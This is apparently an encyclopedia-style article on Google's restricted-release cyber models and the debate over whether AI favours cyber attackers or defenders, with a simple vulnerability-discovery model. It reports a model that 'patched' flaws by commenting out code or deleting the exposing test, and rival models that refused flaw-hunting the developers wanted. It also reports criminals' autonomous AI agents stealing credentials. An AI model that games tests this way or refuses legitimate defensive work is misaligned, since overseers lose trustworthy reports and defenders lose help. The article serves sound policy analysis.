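| Fairwind Program, from September 2026 | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, major technology platforms and security partners | Background checks, strong authentication, named dual-use tasks, no sharing or resale | Google DeepMind |

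In 2025 Google had said its small group of testers would help it learn how people would use the model. The July 2026 pilot was the first of these releases for which Google gave dual use as the reason for limiting access. It wanted to give frontline defenders a head start and reduce the risk of wider misuse. Google repeated this reason in a companion post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.

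Fairwind turned this aim into detailed rules. Google DeepMind checks each applicant's security history and its "record of ethical operations". A partner may give access only to its own staff who work in cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing, and must track their use. Each user must log in individually with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, which will not respond to a fake login page. These rules exist because a background check is of little use if a criminal can steal an approved employee's password, or if an approved company can sell its access to somebody Google has never checked.

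The programme is also much larger than Sec-Gemini's test group, which Bursztein had expected to number in the dozens. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported more than 650 partners at the programme's launch. Google gave priority to the organisations that society most depends on, including those in health care, telecommunications, energy and finance. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with the publicly available models.

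### Why vetted users get looser safeguards

Google gave 3.8 Flash Cyber "a more permissive set of mitigations" than the ordinary model and therefore limited it to trusted defenders. An honest request and a criminal one can be worded identically, so a model given only the code and the request has little basis for telling them apart. A programmer who suspects a flaw may ask for an input that crashes the program, because this proves that the flaw is real and later shows whether the patch works. An attacker would ask for the same input as the first step towards an exploit.

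Strict safeguards therefore get in the way of defenders too. In Google's test on Chrome's code, the newer rival models refused to look for flaws that the browser's own developers wanted to fix. By checking the customer in advance, Google can rely less on the model to guess the purpose of each request. Anthropic applies the same principle to a single underlying model. It offers the model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong cyber safeguards, and to approved security and biomedical organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

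This makes the choice of customers an important safety decision, and Google has published only part of the basis for it. TechRepublic noted in July that the pilot had no public selection criteria. Fairwind's priority groups and background checks are public, but Google DeepMind promises a response to partners who "meet our criteria" without listing those criteria. An applicant can't tell what past conduct would lead to a refusal, or how Google would treat a small security firm that clients hire to break into their systems. Google may have a good reason to keep some details private, since an impostor could use them to prepare a convincing application. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Google chooses its partners by risk or by their value as cloud customers.

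## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more: the argument from 2024 to 2026

Google based its decisions to build and later restrict its security models on a claim about the offense–defense balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking or defending relatively easier. The company set out the claim in a policy paper, *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), 14 months before it announced Sec-Gemini v1.

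### The defender's dilemma

Attackers can choose among many targets and need only one flaw to get in, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Google calls this the defender's dilemma. It added that most organisations have no IT staff, and that an attacker who finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers and users, can keep it secret and use it for years.

Google argued that AI could reverse the dilemma. AI can read far more code than people can, so developers could find flaws before they release a program. It could also give expert help to organisations that have none. Google expected AI to help attackers too, but less, because every attacker already has some skill, while tens of thousands of small organisations know little or nothing about security.

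When they launched Sec-Gemini, Bursztein and Tishchenko repeated a shorter version of the argument, in which AI would shift the balance by "force multiplying cybersecurity professionals". This claim is narrower, because a tool for professionals does not directly help the construction firm in Google's 2024 paper, which has no cybersecurity professionals.

The dilemma is also less one-sided than it sounds. After breaking in, an intruder usually still has to find the valuable data, move between machines and avoid notice, and one mistake can expose them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. They include both "attackers only need one success" and "attackers must penetrate all defenses."

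A more serious reply is that an AI that finds flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers to use, as Google conceded. Finding a flaw is also usually quicker than fixing it. An attacker only needs a working exploit, but a defender has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and get everyone to install it.

In 2024, AI was still poor at both attack and defense. At that year's RSA security conference, Bursztein reported in *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape* that a Google model could patch 15% of a set of simple flaws. Some of its patches only commented out the faulty code or deleted the test that had exposed the problem. He also showed an exploit from a criminal chatbot that clearly did not work. So when he concluded that AI would give the advantage back to defenders, he was predicting that repair would improve at least as much as attack.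 By late 2026, the repair scores of Google's models and the working exploit by Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber showed that these models could do both.

### Explaining known threats and finding new flaws

Google announced Sec-Gemini as a tool for explaining threats that were already documented. Most of the vulnerability information it used was public, so it would mainly have saved an attacker time. That can still do harm, because many organisations are slow to install patches, and a clear account of which old flaws attackers are using successfully would help a beginner choose where to start. But a patch usually exists for such a flaw, and defenders can read the same account.

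A model that finds a new flaw and writes a working exploit for it gives its user an attack that may not have existed before. The victims have no patch to install and no database entry to warn them. This is a much larger risk, and it comes from Google's 2026 cyber models rather than from any capability the company announced for Sec-Gemini v1.

An exploit for a flaw that the manufacturer has just fixed falls between these two cases. The patch shows an attacker which lines of code were wrong. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) warns that AI could automate the step from patch to exploit, which has typically taken attackers days or weeks. A model that only explains the patch does part of this work. The more of the rest a model can do, the less skill the attacker needs.

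### When both sides search harder

Suppose AI makes everyone better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed with a simple model that this could help attackers at first and defenders later. A program has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random and independently of the other. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

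$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

This is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender missed. When both sides find only a few, they rarely find the same ones, and the attacker can use nearly all of its finds. When both come close to finding them all, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because invaders can go around it.

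In practice, defenders do not fix everything in time. The following extension of the model accounts for this, using patching rates invented for illustration. If a program has 100 flaws, each side finds a share $s$ of them, and defenders patch 90% of their finds before an attack, then attackers can use $100 \times s \times (1-0.9s)$ flaws. The table compares this with perfect patching, which the original model assumes, and with a patching rate of 50%.

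| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, all finds patched | Usable flaws, 90% patched in time | Usable flaws, 50% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

If defenders patch 90% of the flaws they find in time, better search tools help attackers until each side finds about 56% of the flaws, and then they help defenders. But even when defenders find every flaw, attackers have 10 left to use, slightly more than the 9.1 they began with. If defenders patch only 50% in time, every improvement in the search helps attackers. Better search tools can eventually favour defenders only if they patch more than half of the flaws they find in time.

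The real numbers could be better or worse than these. If the two sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which helps defenders. But the model leaves out new flaws, and Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that needs protecting. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous. They thought defenders would have the advantage in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

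CSET's earlier *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* also found that patching matters most. In its model, if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without it. This is probably because an exploit works immediately on every unprotected machine, while a patch works only once someone installs it. Installing patches five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter. CSET also says it would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible and probably means several times fewer.

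### Reliability, cost and speed

Lohn concluded that no single answer applies to all of cybersecurity. If AI made all security work cheaper, defenders might gain more because they spend more, but attackers could also afford more attacks. Those attacks might steal more data but cause fewer long disruptions to hospitals or power grids. Whether this would favor attackers depends on what one is trying to protect.

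In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) was cautiously optimistic about hardening computer systems, provided that defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. Defenders design the systems that attackers target, so they can build in ways to slow attackers down. For example, they can lock an account after several wrong passwords or require a person to approve the deletion of critical files. An AI agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a human gains little from that speed while it waits for approval.

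The need for reliability puts defenders at a disadvantage. An attacker whose exploit fails can often try again, but a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Lohn therefore wants AI developers to get more credit for systems that do simple tasks without errors, and wants governments to fund live patching, which repairs a system without shutting it down.

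Withers thinks that AI had helped defenders more than attackers up to 2025, but that three things could reverse this, including unreliability and the cost of running the best models. Suppose it costs $1,000 to examine one program thoroughly with AI. A bank with 5,000 programs would pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay $10,000. Older scanning tools cost almost nothing to run, so the bank could use them everywhere. Withers notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but the newest models remain expensive. Google's case for a small, cheap cyber model is a sensible response, although a cheap model would save attackers money too.

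Withers's remaining concern is full automation. A sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled work, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that carried out every step itself could remove the need for that labor. In September 2025 he still called such an "autonomous hacker" speculative. He said he gave the dangers more space because they would matter so much, not necessarily because the evidence for them was stronger.

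An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that AI will change state attacks on large organisations less than other kinds of attack. Large organisations have more data about their own networks, which makes their defensive AI better. According to the essay, this should calm conflict between states, though a frustrated attacker might gamble on one dramatic strike.

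Smaller organisations don't have this protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the balance between attackers and defenders for "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in security. Attacks have needed skilled people at almost every stage, and turning one vulnerability into an exploit has taken about three weeks on average. A shortage of experts has therefore limited the number of attacks. If AI can replace the experts, organisations that were never worth an expert's time become worth attacking.

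### What has happened so far

Google's best example of AI helping defenders involves a flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into many phones, browsers and other products. Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and the company's Project Zero security team, found the flaw in 2025 with a lead from Google's threat intelligence. Walker wrote that only attackers had known about the flaw and were about to use it. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

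The case supports the idea behind Sec-Gemini, since the intelligence guided the agent's search. But it involves only one flaw, and Walker did not explain how Google knew what the attackers were planning. We also cannot tell from this case how many such flaws Big Sleep missed.

Formal verification may help defenders more in the long run. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as freedom from memory errors. Withers says it has needed specialists and so much manual work that few developers use it outside fields such as aviation and encryption. He thinks AI tools could extend it to far more software.

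Proofs avoid the race that Garfinkel and Dafoe described. If a library is proven free of a certain kind of flaw, attackers cannot find one there, however good their AI is. Lohn had recommended paying for provable security for this reason. But a proof covers only the properties specified, and Withers stresses how hard it is to specify them precisely. Proofs about a library also don't prevent other kinds of security failure, such as an employee giving a password to a stranger.

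Evidence of AI-assisted attacks grew quickly during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the group had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A criminal planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google's early discovery may have prevented this.

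The September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them, according to Townsend's summary in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). The same month, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal whose team of AI agents had stolen the login details. This partly resembles the autonomous hacker that Withers had thought speculative a year earlier, though collecting logins in bulk is much easier than months of hidden sabotage in a power grid.

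Attackers are also getting faster. Withers noted in 2025 that the time between a patch and a working exploit had been shrinking for several years, so AI did not start the trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. By 16 November, Google judged in the next edition of its threat report that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

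These reports can't establish whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, though they make it look as if attackers came out ahead in the autumn of 2026. Victims may report successful attacks, but there is no incident to count when a developer fixes a flaw before anyone uses it. Google also sells protection against the threats it describes. Attackers don't always need new exploits, and Withers noted in 2025 that simple methods were still working for them. In 2007 MITRE had listed 13 "unforgivable" types of flaw that developers should easily catch, and most were still common 18 years later. Developers can remove these flaws without AI, but until they do, even modestly capable AI agents could exploit them on a large scale.

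### The case for and against restricted access

Google has responded by giving selected defenders early access to its strongest cyber models. Withers had suggested something similar in 2025: giving powerful tools first to the people who look after the most critical code.

The illustrative model can be used to estimate how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a new AI tool finds 80% of them, older tools find 50%, and defenders patch 90% of the flaws they find in time. If everyone gets the new tool, attackers have 22.4 usable flaws. If only defenders get it, attackers have 14. Once attackers obtain an equally good tool, that number rises to 22.4, unless defenders have become better at patching in the meantime.

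Restricted access does less for small organisations. Google's 2024 argument depended on AI reaching the many organisations with no expertise, but the Fairwind Program gives priority to governments, large platforms and critical infrastructure. Small firms benefit when a partner repairs a browser or library that they also use, but nobody else will search for flaws in software that only one firm runs. In the same example, if a firm outside the programme and its attackers both have only the older tool, the firm faces 27.5 usable flaws. It would be slightly better off if Google released the new tool to everyone.

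In 2024, Google warned against rules that restrict defenders but not attackers. It was arguing against government limits on AI, such as restrictions on its use in critical infrastructure, but a company's own restrictions can have the same effect. A criminal can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and remove the safeguards. Withers estimated that these models were only months behind the leading ones. If that is still true, a restricted release gives defenders a lead of only months.

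Keeping the best model from attackers would protect defenders more fully if that model found every flaw that weaker models find. Withers called whether it does an important open question, and Google's test on Chrome's V8 engine offers a little evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 issues there, and the two other models found 45 of those between them. But ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 issues in total, so the specialised model missed at least two of them, even though it found more overall. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore find some flaws that a defender with a stronger one has missed.

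A short period of restricted access still seems worthwhile for models that can write working exploits, especially if the partners use that time to secure widely used software. One repair to SQLite can protect millions of people who have never heard of Fairwind. The case for restricting a tool like Sec-Gemini v1, as Google announced it, is much weaker. Explaining known threats gives attackers less new information, and the people who would benefit most from a clear explanation would often never qualify as trusted testers.
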